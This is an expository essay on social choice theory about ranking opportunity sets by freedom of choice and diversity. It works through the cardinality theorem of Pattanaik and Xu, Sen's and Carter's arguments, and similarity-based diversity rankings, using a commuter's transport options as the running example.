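# Ranking opportunity sets by freedom of choice and diversity of options

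## What an opportunity set is and what ranking one means

An opportunity set, or menu, is the set of options from which a person can choose exactly one. A commuter who can travel to work by train, bus or bicycle has an opportunity set with three members. If the bus company cuts her route, the set shrinks to two. Since the 1980s, economists and philosophers in social choice theory, the formal study of how to judge collective decisions and social arrangements, have tried to say when one opportunity set offers more freedom of choice than another. The answer might depend on how many options there are, how much they differ, or how good they are.

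The same comparison arises when a government decides whether patients may choose their hospital. In *Freedom Counts*, a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) point out that in many policy decisions, the state or an employer can provide either a single school, hospital or pension scheme, or a few.

Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, seem to have been the first to approach the question with axioms, or conditions that a ranking must satisfy. Their article appeared in a law-and-economics journal, and economists who took up the subject nearly a decade later did not know of it, according to Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field. Pattanaik was one of those economists. A better-known starting point is *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987), a lecture that the economist Amartya Sen gave in Copenhagen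 in August 1987 and published in 1988. Sen complained that modern economics treats freedom purely as a means to getting good things, and he returned to the subject in papers in 1990 and 1991. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms and proved that only ranking sets by their number of options satisfies all three, a conclusion they themselves found naive. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, dates the literature from that paper.

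### What goes into the set

The options in an opportunity set are mutually exclusive. If the commuter can also cycle to the station and take the train from there, that combination counts as a fourth option.

Deciding how to describe an option is harder, and the formal work mostly leaves it to whoever applies the theory. Sen's lecture has an example that also fits the commuter. Two people own identical bicycles, and one of them is disabled. A list of their possessions would show them as equal, even though they can't do the same things. Sen concludes that the set should contain "functionings", meaning things a person can do or be, such as getting about or being well nourished, rather than goods, which are only means to them.

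Most writers also take the set as given and do not ask why something is missing from it. Barberà and colleagues concede that this leaves out a good deal. Their example is a man who cannot have a career as a footballer. It may matter to his freedom whether the obstacle is a physical handicap or a state decree against black players, yet his opportunity set is the same in both cases. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, follows Sen in distinguishing two aspects of freedom. The "process aspect" concerns how the choice came about: whether the person made it herself, without pressure, from a set that nobody had tampered with. The "opportunity aspect" concerns which options were in the set, and it is the only aspect that a ranking of opportunity sets can capture.

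Whether the commuter can have a seat on the train also depends on who else wants one, so it is not obvious that "a seat" belongs in her set. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, address this problem for procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting what they want. They hold everyone else's reported preferences fixed and define a person's menu as all the outcomes she could bring about by changing her own report. A voter in a yes-or-no ballot then has the menu {Yes, No} if her vote would decide the result, and a menu with one member otherwise.

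### Notation

Let X be the finite set of all options, here {train, bus, bicycle}. An opportunity set is any non-empty subset of X. Three options give seven opportunity sets (n options give 2ⁿ − 1): the full set, three pairs, and three single-member sets. A single-member set is a no-choice situation. The braces distinguish the option "bicycle" from {bicycle}, the opportunity set of someone who can only cycle.

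For two opportunity sets A and B, write

A ≽ B

for "A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B". If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, then A offers strictly more, and we write A ≻ B. If both hold, the two sets offer equal freedom, and we write A ∼ B. A relation of this sort is a freedom ranking.

A ranking is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. It is complete if, for any A and B, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. A ranking with both properties is an ordering.

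Transitivity is hard to give up. A ranking can more easily do without completeness, but it then leaves some pairs of sets unranked. On the most cautious ranking, A ≽ B holds exactly when A contains everything in B. This places {train, bus} above {train}, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't compare {train, bus} with {bicycle}, or {train} with {bus}. The seven sets form 21 pairs, of which the cautious ranking orders 12 and leaves 9 open. Foster calls this incompleteness severe, and most of the less cautious rules are proposals for ranking the remaining pairs.

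The commuter also has preferences among the options themselves. We write x R y when she finds x at least as good as y. R compares options, while ≽ compares sets, and much of the dispute is about how far ≽ should depend on R. Barberà and colleagues begin their survey by showing how little follows from R alone. They take a person who prefers x to y, ask how {x}, {y} and {x, y} should rank, and find a reasonable case for six different answers, depending on what the sets represent. Here are four of the six, for a commuter who prefers the bicycle to the bus.

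| What the set {bicycle, bus} stands for | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Chance decides which one she uses | {bicycle} ≻ {bicycle, bus} ≻ {bus} |
| She chooses, and only the journey she makes matters | {bicycle} ∼ {bicycle, bus} ≻ {bus} |
| She chooses, and both the journey and her freedom matter | {bicycle, bus} ≻ {bicycle} ≻ {bus} |
| She chooses, and only her freedom matters | {bicycle, bus} ≻ {bicycle} ∼ {bus} |

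The bottom row is the only one in which her liking for the bicycle leaves no trace.

### The indirect-utility rule

Standard economics goes by the journey she makes. Under the indirect-utility rule, a set is exactly as good as the best option in it. If max(A) is the person's favourite option in A, then

A ≽ B if and only if max(A) R max(B).

Suppose the commuter prefers the bicycle to the train and the train to the bus. The seven sets then fall into three tiers. Four of them contain the bicycle, and these tie at the top. Below them {train, bus} ties with {train}, and {bus} comes last. Now start from the full set and take away the train. Nothing changes, since the bicycle is still there. Take away the bus as well, and still nothing changes:

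{train, bus, bicycle} ∼ {bicycle}.

She had three ways of getting to work and now has one, but this rule ranks the two sets equally. If she had lost only the bicycle, her set would have dropped a tier, even though she would still have had two options.

Sen makes the same point about a consumer's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford. If she lost every bundle except the one she was going to buy, she would be exactly as well off as before under the standard theory. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By the usual method, a world in which she can only become a civil engineer is equivalent to one in which she chooses civil engineering from a wide range of attractive careers.

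I would not want these examples to make the rule sound sillier than it is.

If all that matters about a menu is what the chooser ends up with, and she knows what she wants, then the options she would turn down add nothing to the menu's value. The rule is also simple, since it needs only one preference ordering. It loses its appeal if she might change her mind, or if the options she rejects matter to her in some other way, as the difference between fasting and starving suggests they can.

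Sen also objects to inferring from the standard view that a person's freedom cannot have changed unless what she chooses has changed. Even if losing the train and the bus does the commuter no harm, she may still be less free than before, because measuring harm is different from measuring freedom.

### How the axiomatic method works

Theorists use the axiomatic method to find out what a rule commits its user to, rather than trading examples for and against it indefinitely. They write down conditions on ≽, called axioms, each simple enough to judge by itself, and then work out which rankings satisfy all of them. There may be exactly one such ranking, a whole family, or none. If there is none, anyone who liked all the axioms has to give up at least one.

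The indirect-utility rule makes a good first case. The economist David Kreps proved in 1979 that, among orderings, a single axiom picks it out. Barberà and colleagues call the axiom extension robustness:

If A ≽ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B.

Under this axiom, a menu does not improve when we add the contents of another menu that is no better. An ordering of opportunity sets satisfies the axiom if and only if it is the indirect-utility ranking for some ordering R of the options.

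The indirect-utility rule satisfies the axiom because, if the favourite in A is at least as good as the favourite in B, it is still a favourite in A ∪ B, so A and A ∪ B tie. For the other direction, we define x R y to mean {x} ≽ {y} and list the members of any set from best to worst as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Since {x₁} ≽ {x₂}, the axiom gives {x₁} ∼ {x₁, x₂}. Since {x₁} ≽ {x₃} as well, transitivity gives {x₁, x₂} ≽ {x₃}, and so {x₁, x₂} ∼ {x₁, x₂, x₃} by the axiom. Repeating this step shows that the whole set ties with {x₁}. Every set therefore ranks where its best member would rank alone, as the indirect-utility rule requires.

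The R in this theorem need not be the person's actual preference ordering, since the axiom does not refer to her preferences. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, links the two by adding an axiom that {x} ≽ {y} holds exactly when x R y does, where R is now her actual preference ordering.

If ≽ compares sets by freedom, extension robustness conflicts with the view that a second option always adds freedom, so that {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. For example, if the options are a train and a bus, completeness requires either {train} ≽ {bus} or {bus} ≽ {train}. If {train} ≽ {bus}, extension robustness gives {train} ∼ {train, bus}, which contradicts the claim that the bus adds freedom. If {bus} ≽ {train}, it gives {bus} ∼ {train, bus}, which contradicts the claim that the train adds freedom. So no ordering satisfies both conditions, and anyone who uses the indirect-utility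 rule to measure freedom has to deny that a second option always adds freedom.

### Freedom, diversity and value

The proof does not determine which condition to drop. The choice depends on what ≽ is meant to measure, and writers on opportunity sets have wanted it to measure at least three things: how much freedom a set offers, how diverse its options are, and how valuable the set is to have.

Ranking two sets by size, diversity or value can give different results. Suppose one commuter can catch a bus at 8.00, 8.05 or 8.10, and another can take the train or cycle. The first has more options, but the second has more diverse ones. If both have bad knees and feel sick on trains, the three buses are the more valuable set. People can still disagree about which commuter has more freedom. Someone who counts options will pick the first, while someone who thinks near-duplicates add little or nothing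 will pick the second.

The two ideas people most often confuse are freedom and value. Barberà and colleagues take from the philosopher Martin van Hees a distinction between the content of freedom and the value we attach to it, which allows A to offer more freedom than B even if the extra freedom is worth nothing to the person who has it. People can also get what they value without being free. Basteck and Lojkine mention the slave of a benevolent master and the citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority, both of whom may get everything they want without having any say in it. Given this distinction, someone who hates buses can accept {bicycle} ∼ {bus} as a claim about freedom and still say that {bicycle} is much the better set to have. Some writers blur this distinction by using the term "effective freedom" to mean freedom that has value on some account of what makes freedom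 valuable.

Ordinary people seem to distinguish how free a person is from how well placed she is. Ferreira and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of opportunity sets in a hospital-choice setting and asked, for each pair, which set gave more freedom of choice, which contained the best option, and which was best overall. Most participants answered the question about freedom as if they were counting options. Their overall judgements fitted a much wider mixture of rules, most of which took account of how good the options were. The pattern was much the same in all ten countries surveyed. These answers are evidence against the suggestion that only theorists would draw the distinction, though a survey cannot settle what freedom is.

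A thing has instrumental value if it is a means to something else worth having, and intrinsic value if it is worth having as an end. Under the indirect-utility rule, freedom has only instrumental value, because adding an option improves a set only when that option is better than everything already in it.

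## Ranking sets by the number of options

Anyone who thinks that freedom consists in more than getting one's favourite can start by counting. Under the cardinality rule, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of the same size tie:

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, contrast this with the indirect-utility rule by means of two dinner menus. Someone who likes steak best does better with {steak} than with {monkfish, lamb, risotto, salad} if only the meal matters. By the cardinality rule the second menu wins, four to one.

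Hardly anyone defends the rule as it stands. It is studied because Pattanaik and Xu derived it from three conditions that are much harder to reject than the rule itself.

### The three axioms

Under indifference between no-choice situations, any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. For all options x and y,

{x} ∼ {y}.

The reasoning is that a person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is, so all single-option sets offer the same freedom of choice. Jones and Sugden had already used this axiom in 1982, calling it the "principle of no choice". It concerns only freedom, not how good the single option is.

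Strict monotonicity covers the smallest possible improvement, from one option to two. For any two different options x and y,

{x, y} ≻ {x}.

Independence is the axiom that adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. For all sets A and B, and any option z that is in neither,

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

Because the axiom is an "if and only if" condition, neither adding z to both sets nor removing it from both can change their ranking. Since the axiom also holds with A and B swapped, it preserves both ties and strict rankings.

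Pattanaik and Xu prove that a transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the cardinality rule. They do not need to assume that the ranking is complete, because this follows from the axioms.

### The proof

Counting satisfies the axioms because all single-member sets have size one, two is more than one, and adding the same new option to two sets raises both sizes by one. It is harder to show that any transitive ranking that satisfies the axioms must agree with counting. The argument below slightly shortens the one that Barberà and colleagues give.

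We first show that sets of equal size tie. For sets with one option, this is indifference between no-choice situations. For larger sets, we use induction. We suppose that all sets with n options tie and show that all sets with n + 1 options must then tie too. Let A and B be two sets with n + 1 options each.

Suppose A and B have an option in common. Removing it from both leaves n options in each, so by supposition the remainders tie. By independence, they still tie when the shared option is added back, so A ∼ B.

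If A and B have no options in common, we can form a set C by replacing one option in B with one from A. C has n + 1 options and overlaps with both A and B, so A ∼ C and C ∼ B by the previous paragraph. By transitivity, A ∼ B.

Suppose a commuter can take a train, a bus or a bicycle. Removing the train from {train, bus} and {train, bicycle} leaves {bus} and {bicycle}, which tie because neither offers a choice. Adding the train back to both preserves the tie. Two pairs with no overlap require a fourth option. If she can also walk, the pairs {train, bus} and {bicycle, walk} can each be compared with {train, walk}. The first ties with it because {bus} ∼ {walk}, and the second because {bicycle} ∼ {train}, so the two pairs also tie with each other.

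Sets of three tie by the same argument. To compare {train, bus, bicycle} with {train, bus, walk}, we remove the train from both. This leaves the pairs {bus, bicycle} and {bus, walk}, and we have just seen that pairs tie.

It remains to show that larger sets rank above smaller ones. Let A be any set, x a member of A, and y an option outside A. Strict monotonicity gives {x, y} ≻ {x}. We then add the other members of A to both sides, one at a time. Each is new to both sides, so independence preserves the strict ranking at every step, which gives A ∪ {y} ≻ A. Now suppose A is larger than B, and choose a subset of A the same size as B. That subset ties with B, and each remaining member of A we add back gives a strictly higher-ranked set. By transitivity, A ≻ B.

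With three options, this step starts with {train, bicycle} ≻ {train} and adds the bus to both sides to get {train, bus, bicycle} ≻ {train, bus}.

The commuter's original seven sets now form three tiers, with the full set on top, the three pairs below it and the three single-member sets at the bottom. The cautious ranking, which uses containment alone, left nine of the 21 comparisons open, and the axioms settle them all. Three are between single-member sets, which tie by indifference between no-choice situations. Three are between pairs, which tie by independence. The last three are between a pair and the set containing only the option it lacks, such as {train, bus} and {bicycle}. The pair ranks higher because {train, bus} ≻ {train} ∼ {bicycle}.

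Gekker and Piggins call the theorem very surprising, but Foster finds it almost natural once each set is written as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every option present. Independence is then a version of the separability condition that economists use when they want a total to be a sum of separate contributions. Indifference between no-choice situations makes all the contributions equal, so the sum is a count of the options. It is still unusual that the ranking turns out to be complete when no one assumed it would be.

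The theorem applies only to finite sets. If one commuter can leave home at any moment between eight and nine, and another at any moment in the first minute after eight, both have infinitely many options, so counting does not distinguish them. Barberà and colleagues report that Pattanaik and Xu later proposed four conditions for such cases, and that ranking by volume (here, length of time) meets them. By this measure, the first commuter's set is sixty times as large as the second's. But ranking by length is not an extension of counting, because any finite list of departure times has length zero, so a choice of three buses would rank equal to a choice of one.

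### What each axiom contributes

To show that none of the axioms is redundant, we need three rankings, each of which breaks one axiom and satisfies the other two.

| Ranking | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Give each option a positive weight, not all equal, and add up the weights in the set | Indifference between no-choice situations | With weights of 3 for the train and 2 for the bus, {train} ≻ {bus} |
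| All sets tie | Strict monotonicity | {train, bus} ∼ {train} |
| All sets with two or more options tie, and all of them beat single-member sets | Independence | {train, bus} ≻ {train}, but after adding the bicycle to both, {train, bus, bicycle} ∼ {train, bicycle} |

Adding up weights satisfies strict monotonicity because every weight is positive, and independence because adding a new option to two sets raises both totals by the same amount. This method is a serious alternative to counting and has its own theorem, by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, which Barberà and colleagues describe. The theorem concerns a society in which only a limited number of people can have each option. It requires that a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set it contains, and that reshuffling options among people cannot make everyone freer. Any ordering that meets both conditions ranks sets by summed weights.

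Foster also asks how much of the theorem survives when we weaken an axiom instead of dropping it. Suppose first that adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it. Then only two rankings satisfy the axioms: counting, and the ranking on which all sets tie. The strictness in strict monotonicity therefore only excludes a ranking that nobody wants.

Foster accepts the half of Independence which says that adding the same option to two sets should not reverse their order, but he objects to the other half, which says that removing a shared option must preserve their order. Two sets might tie only because both contain an option so good that the differences between their other options no longer matter. Keeping only the first half gives a family of capped counts, in which freedom rises with each option up to some number k and then stops. The last ranking in the table is the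 case k = 2, and ordinary counting is the case in which the cap is never reached.

All these rankings still depend only on the number of options. Foster concludes that indifference between no-choice situations is the key axiom. Pattanaik and Xu had blamed a different axiom, citing an example about cars.

### The train and the two cars

The example appears in van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Suppose the options are a train, a blue car and a red car. By indifference between no-choice situations,

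{train} ∼ {blue car}.

The red car is in neither set, so we may add it to both, and by independence

{train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}.

Almost everyone thinks that ranking sets by the number of options is wrong. A person who can choose between a train and a car has more freedom of choice than one who can choose between two cars that differ only in color.

According to van Hees, Pattanaik and Xu therefore regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility theorem rather than a case for counting. An impossibility theorem shows that no ranking satisfies every condition on some attractive list. If we add a fourth condition to their list, that {train, red car} ≻ {blue car, red car}, no ranking can satisfy all four. The contradiction follows from the two lines above, without strict monotonicity or transitivity.

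Someone who trusts the judgement about the cars must give up one of the two axioms used in those lines. Pattanaik and Xu suggested giving up independence, because it ignores how the new option relates to those already in the set. The red car, for example, is very different from the train but nearly a duplicate of the blue car.

They were right about this, because giving up indifference between no-choice situations does not save independence. Suppose two companies run trains on the same line that are identical except that one is green and the other grey, and we judge that one train and one car always offer more freedom than two trains or two cars. Assume {green train} and {blue car} are comparable, but allow them to rank either way. If {green train} ≽ {blue car}, then by independence we can add the grey train to both, so two trains offer at least as much freedom as a car and a train. If {blue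 car} ≽ {green train}, we can add the red car to both, so two cars offer at least as much freedom as a train and a car. Both results contradict our judgement, so independence is incompatible with a preference for variety whenever the two single-member sets are comparable.

This argument uses only the half of independence about adding options, which Foster considers beyond dispute. His capped counts do not help with the cars. Weights do not help either, because a heavier weight for trains fixes the case of the two cars but makes the case of the two trains worse.

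Van Hees also derives the cardinality rule in a second way that doesn't explicitly assume independence. Suppose that adding x or y to the same set always produces equally free sets, and that every addition increases freedom. We can then turn any set into any other set of the same size by swapping one option at a time, without changing the degree of freedom, and larger sets again offer more freedom. The car example challenges both derivations because they assume that options are interchangeable, whereas adding a train to {blue car} does not give the same freedom as adding a red car.

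Pattanaik and Xu themselves went on to propose counting groups of similar options in place of single ones.

### Sen's objection

Sen objected that the cardinality rule ignores how good the options are. Under the rule, three dreadful options tie with three excellent ones. Taking variety into account would not solve this, since dreadful options can be just as varied as excellent ones.

Sen's best-known example, which Barberà and colleagues quote, is about getting home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. Indifference between no-choice situations implies that he is equally free in both, but Sen finds it absurd to say that he has as much "effective freedom" in the first case as in the second. He objects to strict monotonicity for a similar reason: if he can already walk home, permission to hop does not seem to add much to his freedom.

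Counting can be criticized for ignoring the quality of options or for ignoring their variety, and the two objections call for different changes. To account for quality, we can drop indifference between no-choice situations and give better options larger weights, while keeping independence. Accounting for variety requires dropping independence, as the example of the two trains shows.

Sen's objection led to a large literature on rankings that use the chooser's preferences or those that a reasonable person might hold. Even so, Gekker and Piggins observed in 2009 that most authors still used strict monotonicity in some form.

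### Carter's defence of counting

The political philosopher Ian Carter rejects both charges, and his 1999 book *A Measure of Freedom* is the fullest defence of a purely quantitative measure. In answer to Sen, he distinguishes the amount of freedom a person has from the value of that freedom. Walking home is better than hopping home, but someone who may only walk does not therefore have *more* freedom than someone who may only hop.

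Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, compares two people's bags of apples. We can ask who has more apples, who has more varieties and who has better apples, and having better apples does not mean having more. We can also ask who is better placed with regard to apples, which may depend on all three. Garnett thinks that writers who include preferences in a measure of the *extent* of freedom have confused being better placed with having more.

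The philosopher Matthew Kramer replies that "overall freedom" is ambiguous. It can mean a bare quantity or a quantity adjusted for importance, and Carter begs the question by assuming that his opponents must mean the bare quantity. Garnett is not persuaded, because the dispute is about the phrase "an amount of freedom", and it is fair to expect an amount to be a matter of quantity. Carter and Garnett seem to me to be right on this point. Sen has shown that counting options is a bad guide to how good a set is to have, but someone can accept this and still measure freedom by counting.

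The example of the cars is harder for Carter, because the judgement about it does not seem to be about value. Someone who detests trains can still see that a train and a car offer a wider choice than two cars. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, notes that supporters and opponents of measuring freedom by its value agree that, other things being equal, a more diverse set offers more overall freedom.

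Carter answers that variety needs no separate term, because a fine enough count of options already includes it. Instead of counting a few broad options such as "train" and "red car", he counts all the physical changes a person can make to her surroundings. Garnett quotes his example of washing powder. The first brand on the shelf makes it possible to wash one's clothes. If a second brand does exactly the same things, it adds only the possibility of taking that box instead of the first. A shopper with 21 brands therefore need not have three times the freedom of a shopper with seven.

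Suppose the red car and the blue car can each take a traveller to the same 20 villages, and the train goes to 5 city centres where nobody can park. If we count the places she can reach, {blue car, red car} scores 20 and {train, red car} scores 25. Here, counting alone is enough to rank the more varied set higher.

Independence fails for vehicles, even though every place counts equally, because the same new option can add different amounts to different sets. The red car adds 20 places to {train} and none to {blue car}. Indifference between no-choice situations fails as well, since {blue car} scores 20 and {train} scores 5. This second failure matters less, because someone who owns one car and can drive it to 20 villages is not really in a no-choice situation.

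Carter's own formula instead counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together, as Garnett explains. Kramer noticed that washing one's clothes therefore enters the sum once with buying Persil and again with buying Daz, so the second brand adds much more than one extra box of detergent. In the invented case, each village would count once with the red car and once with the blue, and the formula would wrongly rank the two cars, with a score of 40, above the car and the train, with 25.

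Carter conceded in 2004 that his argument about variety was inconsistent with his formula. He kept the argument and said that he would like to think the formula was at fault.

Garnett has another test, which even a better formula might fail. One restaurant offers fifty wines of different varieties, and another offers fifty merlots. All the bottles are the same size, strength and price. The first list is plainly more varied, but a diner could do nothing after a bottle of Chianti that she could not do after a bottle of merlot. She could savour the Chianti's bouquet, but Carter's approach treats this as a redescription of drinking the Chianti, not an extra action. Fine counting detects variety when different options lead to different further actions, but here the variety is in the wines themselves.

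Carter claimed only that a physical count approximates variety, and the wine lists do not refute that. But they do make his position awkward, since if we value the count for approximating variety, we might as well measure variety itself.

*Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (Carter 2004) takes another approach by separating freedom from freedom of choice. Carter argues that a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, or gain in one without gaining in the other. A commuter whose only option is a train is free to take it but has no freedom of choice. On this view, {train} ∼ {bus} is much more plausible as a statement about freedom of choice than about freedom, since two people with no choice might still differ in how much they are free to do. Carter complains that economists tend to treat "freedom" as short for "freedom of choice", and he thinks this is why the 1990 axioms cause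 so much trouble.

In *Freedom Without Trimmings*, Carter (2022) examines Kramer's attempt to build value into the measure of freedom by treating each particular freedom as either valuable or not valuable. This avoids a paradox that arises when a measure sorts freedoms into valuable, disvaluable and neither, but Carter argues that it creates conceptual problems of its own. He recommends a conception of freedom that leaves value out.

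### What counts as one option

To count options, we first have to decide what counts as one option. The theorem assumes this has been done, since the members of the set X are given. In practice, whoever lists the options can decide the result. Suppose that the train in Pattanaik and Xu's example is red and has 300 seats.

| What makes two journeys different options | {red train, red car} | {blue car, red car} |
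|---|---|---|
| The vehicle and its colour | 2 | 2 |
| The kind of vehicle | 2 | 1 |
| The colour alone | 1 | 2 |
| The seat she travels in (one driver's seat per car) | 301 | 2 |
| Whether she gets to work | 1 | 1 |

Every line applies the cardinality rule correctly. The set containing the train and the car ranks higher on two of the lines, ties on two and ranks lower on one.

The same thing happens to an older measure that Carter built on. According to Barberà and colleagues, the philosopher Hillel Steiner divides the number of listed actions a person is free to perform by the total number on the list. If a city bans cycling, a commuter who could otherwise take the train, the bus or a bicycle keeps two of her three options. If the list counts cycling by each of 20 routes separately, she keeps two of 22.

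Some of these descriptions are silly, but we need a reason for calling any one of them right. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that someone who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop. Garnett asks why we agree so readily. We sort these occupations into poetry and baseball, but we could also sort them by first letter, which would group the pitcher with the poet and separate the shortstop. Nobody does this, because nobody has any use for it. Our judgements of likeness depend on our interests. Shnayderman raises a related worry about Carter when he says that diversity seems to depend on how *significantly* a person's freedoms differ.

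Robert Sugden, who had helped to start the subject in 1982, argued in 2003 that any measure of opportunity must impose some structure on the options, and that unless this structure is arbitrary, it will rest on assumptions about what people normally want. Such a measure is therefore biased against people who want something nobody has thought of. Sugden also did not accept that Carter's physical changes are a neutral basis for measurement. A physicist sees a change when objects move, but a biologist or an artist would look for other kinds of change, and he asked why physics should decide what counts.

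In his reply, Carter distinguishes two requirements one might place on a measure. The first is that our reasons for adopting it involve no values. Carter admits that his measure fails this requirement, because he adopts it on the grounds that he values autonomy and progress. The second is that the measure should not favour one citizen's way of life over another's. He thinks a physical measure does well here, since it counts freedom of movement the same whether people use it to go to church or to the races.

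Garnett doubts that this answers Sugden's point that a concern for originality calls for a neutrality no measure could supply. But he thinks Carter's reply is basically sound. If we value room for people to live in their own way, we value something fairly definite, and we can ask which description of the options captures it best. This gives us grounds for rejecting some lines of the table. For example, no plausible reason for caring about a commuter's freedom would lead us to count her options by the colour of the train.

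However, it does not give us a single way to count options. Someone who cares about where the commuter can go and someone who cares about how she can travel have reasonable grounds for counting her options differently.

Garnett keeps the number of options as one of three parts of his measure, alongside their variety and value. He does so out of caution, because any judgement of variety relies on somebody's way of dividing up the world, and counting gives some weight to distinctions that person may have overlooked. He doesn't suggest that the weight should always be large. For example, he thinks we should hardly care whether a fridge holds 50 or 500 identical cans of Coke.

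## Treating similar options as one

Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence for the trouble with the two cars, and ten years later they proposed a rule that does without it. In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), they assume that we can say of any two options whether or not they are similar. We then sort the options in a set into groups, putting each option in exactly one group and making sure that all the members of a group are similar to one another. There may be several ways to do this, and we pick one with as few groups as possible. If g(A) is that smallest number of groups, then

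A ≽ B if and only if g(A) ≥ g(B).

The yes-or-no judgement is a similarity relation, which means that every option is similar to itself, and if x is similar to y, then y is similar to x.

Suppose the red car and the blue car are similar, and the train is similar to neither. The two cars fit into one group, while {train, red car} needs two, so the set with the train ranks higher. The rule also works for the green and grey trains, which need only one group, while a train and a car need two.

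*Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) illustrates the idea with political parties. Voters in one country can choose among four right-wing parties with nearly identical platforms and one centrist party. Voters in another can choose among four nearly identical left-wing parties and one centrist party. If the centrists are unlike the others, each country has two groups of parties, so the two sets tie. If a new left-wing party is then added to both sets, the first country has three groups while the second still has two. This violates independence, under which adding the same option to both sets cannot break a tie.

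The rule also breaks strict monotonicity, because {blue car, red car} ties with {blue car}. Someone might agree that a second colour adds less than a train would but still insist that it adds something. Using the number of options to break ties would meet this objection, since it would rank the two cars above one car but below a car and a train. Giving the second colour no weight, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does, is easier to accept as a claim about diversity than as a claim about freedom, and the joint article by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu presents the rule as a ranking of sets by diversity.

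### The axioms and the theorem

The first of the rule's three axioms is the familiar indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ∼ {y} for all x and y.

Monotonicity now depends on similarity. Let A be a set of options that are all similar to one another, and let x be an option outside A.

- If x is similar to every member of A, then A ∪ {x} ∼ A.
- If x is dissimilar to at least one member of A, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A.

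Composition consistency concerns what happens when we merge sets. Take any sets A and B. Let C and D be sets whose members are all similar to one another, where C shares no options with A, and D shares none with B. Suppose also that merging C into A raises the number of groups, so that g(A ∪ C) > g(A). Then

- if A ≽ B and C ≽ D, then A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ D;
- if A ≻ B and C ≽ D, then A ∪ C ≻ B ∪ D.

The proviso about the number of groups prevents the old paradox. Let A and B both be {blue car}, let C be {red car} and let D be {train}. Without the proviso, the axiom would imply that having two cars is at least as good as having a car and a train. With it, the axiom does not apply, because adding the red car to {blue car} does not increase the number of groups.

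As Bossert and colleagues restate the theorem, a reflexive and transitive ranking of the subsets of a finite X satisfies these three axioms if and only if it ranks sets by g. (A reflexive ranking places every set at least as high as itself.) The axioms again imply completeness.

The argument resembles the one for counting, with groups in place of options. We can build any group of similar options one at a time, and by the first half of monotonicity, adding each option leaves the group's ranking unchanged. So every group of similar options ties with a single option, and by indifference all these groups tie with one another. If two sets need n groups each, we can sort each set into n groups and remove one group from each. The remainders need n − 1 groups each. If all sets that need n − 1 groups tie, then the remainders tie, and by composition consistency the original sets tie too. By induction,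 all sets that need the same number of groups tie.

For the strict part, the second half of monotonicity ranks a set of two dissimilar options above a set containing only one of them, so two groups rank above one. The strict half of composition consistency then lets us add a further group to both sides, so three groups rank above two. We can repeat this step for any number of groups.

The theorem gives its rule less support than the 1990 theorem gave to counting. None of the three 1990 axioms refers to the number of options, so it is surprising that together they imply counting. Composition consistency, however, has a proviso that depends on g, the smallest number of groups, which the rule itself uses to rank sets. Anyone who doubts that sets should be ranked by g has little reason to accept this axiom. In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, Lahiri (2001) found another set of axioms that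 only this rule satisfies. He keeps indifference between no-choice situations and adds a strong monotonicity axiom and a weak composition axiom, both defined relative to the similarity relation.

### When similarity is not transitive

If similarity were transitive, so that x was similar to z whenever x was similar to y and y to z, the options would fall into fixed kinds. The rule would then count kinds, which is the cardinality rule with a coarser list of options. But similarity is often not transitive, and Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, think it isn't in almost all interesting cases.

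Similarity can fail to be transitive, usually because small differences add up. Suppose a commuter can catch a bus at 8.00, 8.05 or 8.10, and two departures are similar if they are no more than five minutes apart. The 8.00 is similar to the 8.05, and the 8.05 to the 8.10, but the 8.00 is not similar to the 8.10. If similarity had to be transitive, a service every five minutes all day would count as a single departure. Transitivity can also fail because options resemble each other in different ways. An electric bicycle is much like both an ordinary bicycle and a moped, but an ordinary bicycle is not much like a moped.

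Bossert and colleagues work through a case with this structure, in which x is similar to y and y to z, but x is not similar to z. With x, y and z as the three buses, the seven opportunity sets rank as follows:

{x, z} ∼ {x, y, z} ≻ {x} ∼ {y} ∼ {z} ∼ {x, y} ∼ {y, z}.

The full set needs two groups. The 8.05 can go with the earlier bus, which gives {x, y} and {z}, or with the later one, which gives {x} and {y, z}. The similarity relation favours neither grouping, so we cannot say which kind of option the 8.05 belongs to. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the number of groups.

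The 8.05 also adds nothing for a commuter who already has the other two buses, since {x, z} ties with {x, y, z}. That seems reasonable if five minutes makes no difference to anyone.

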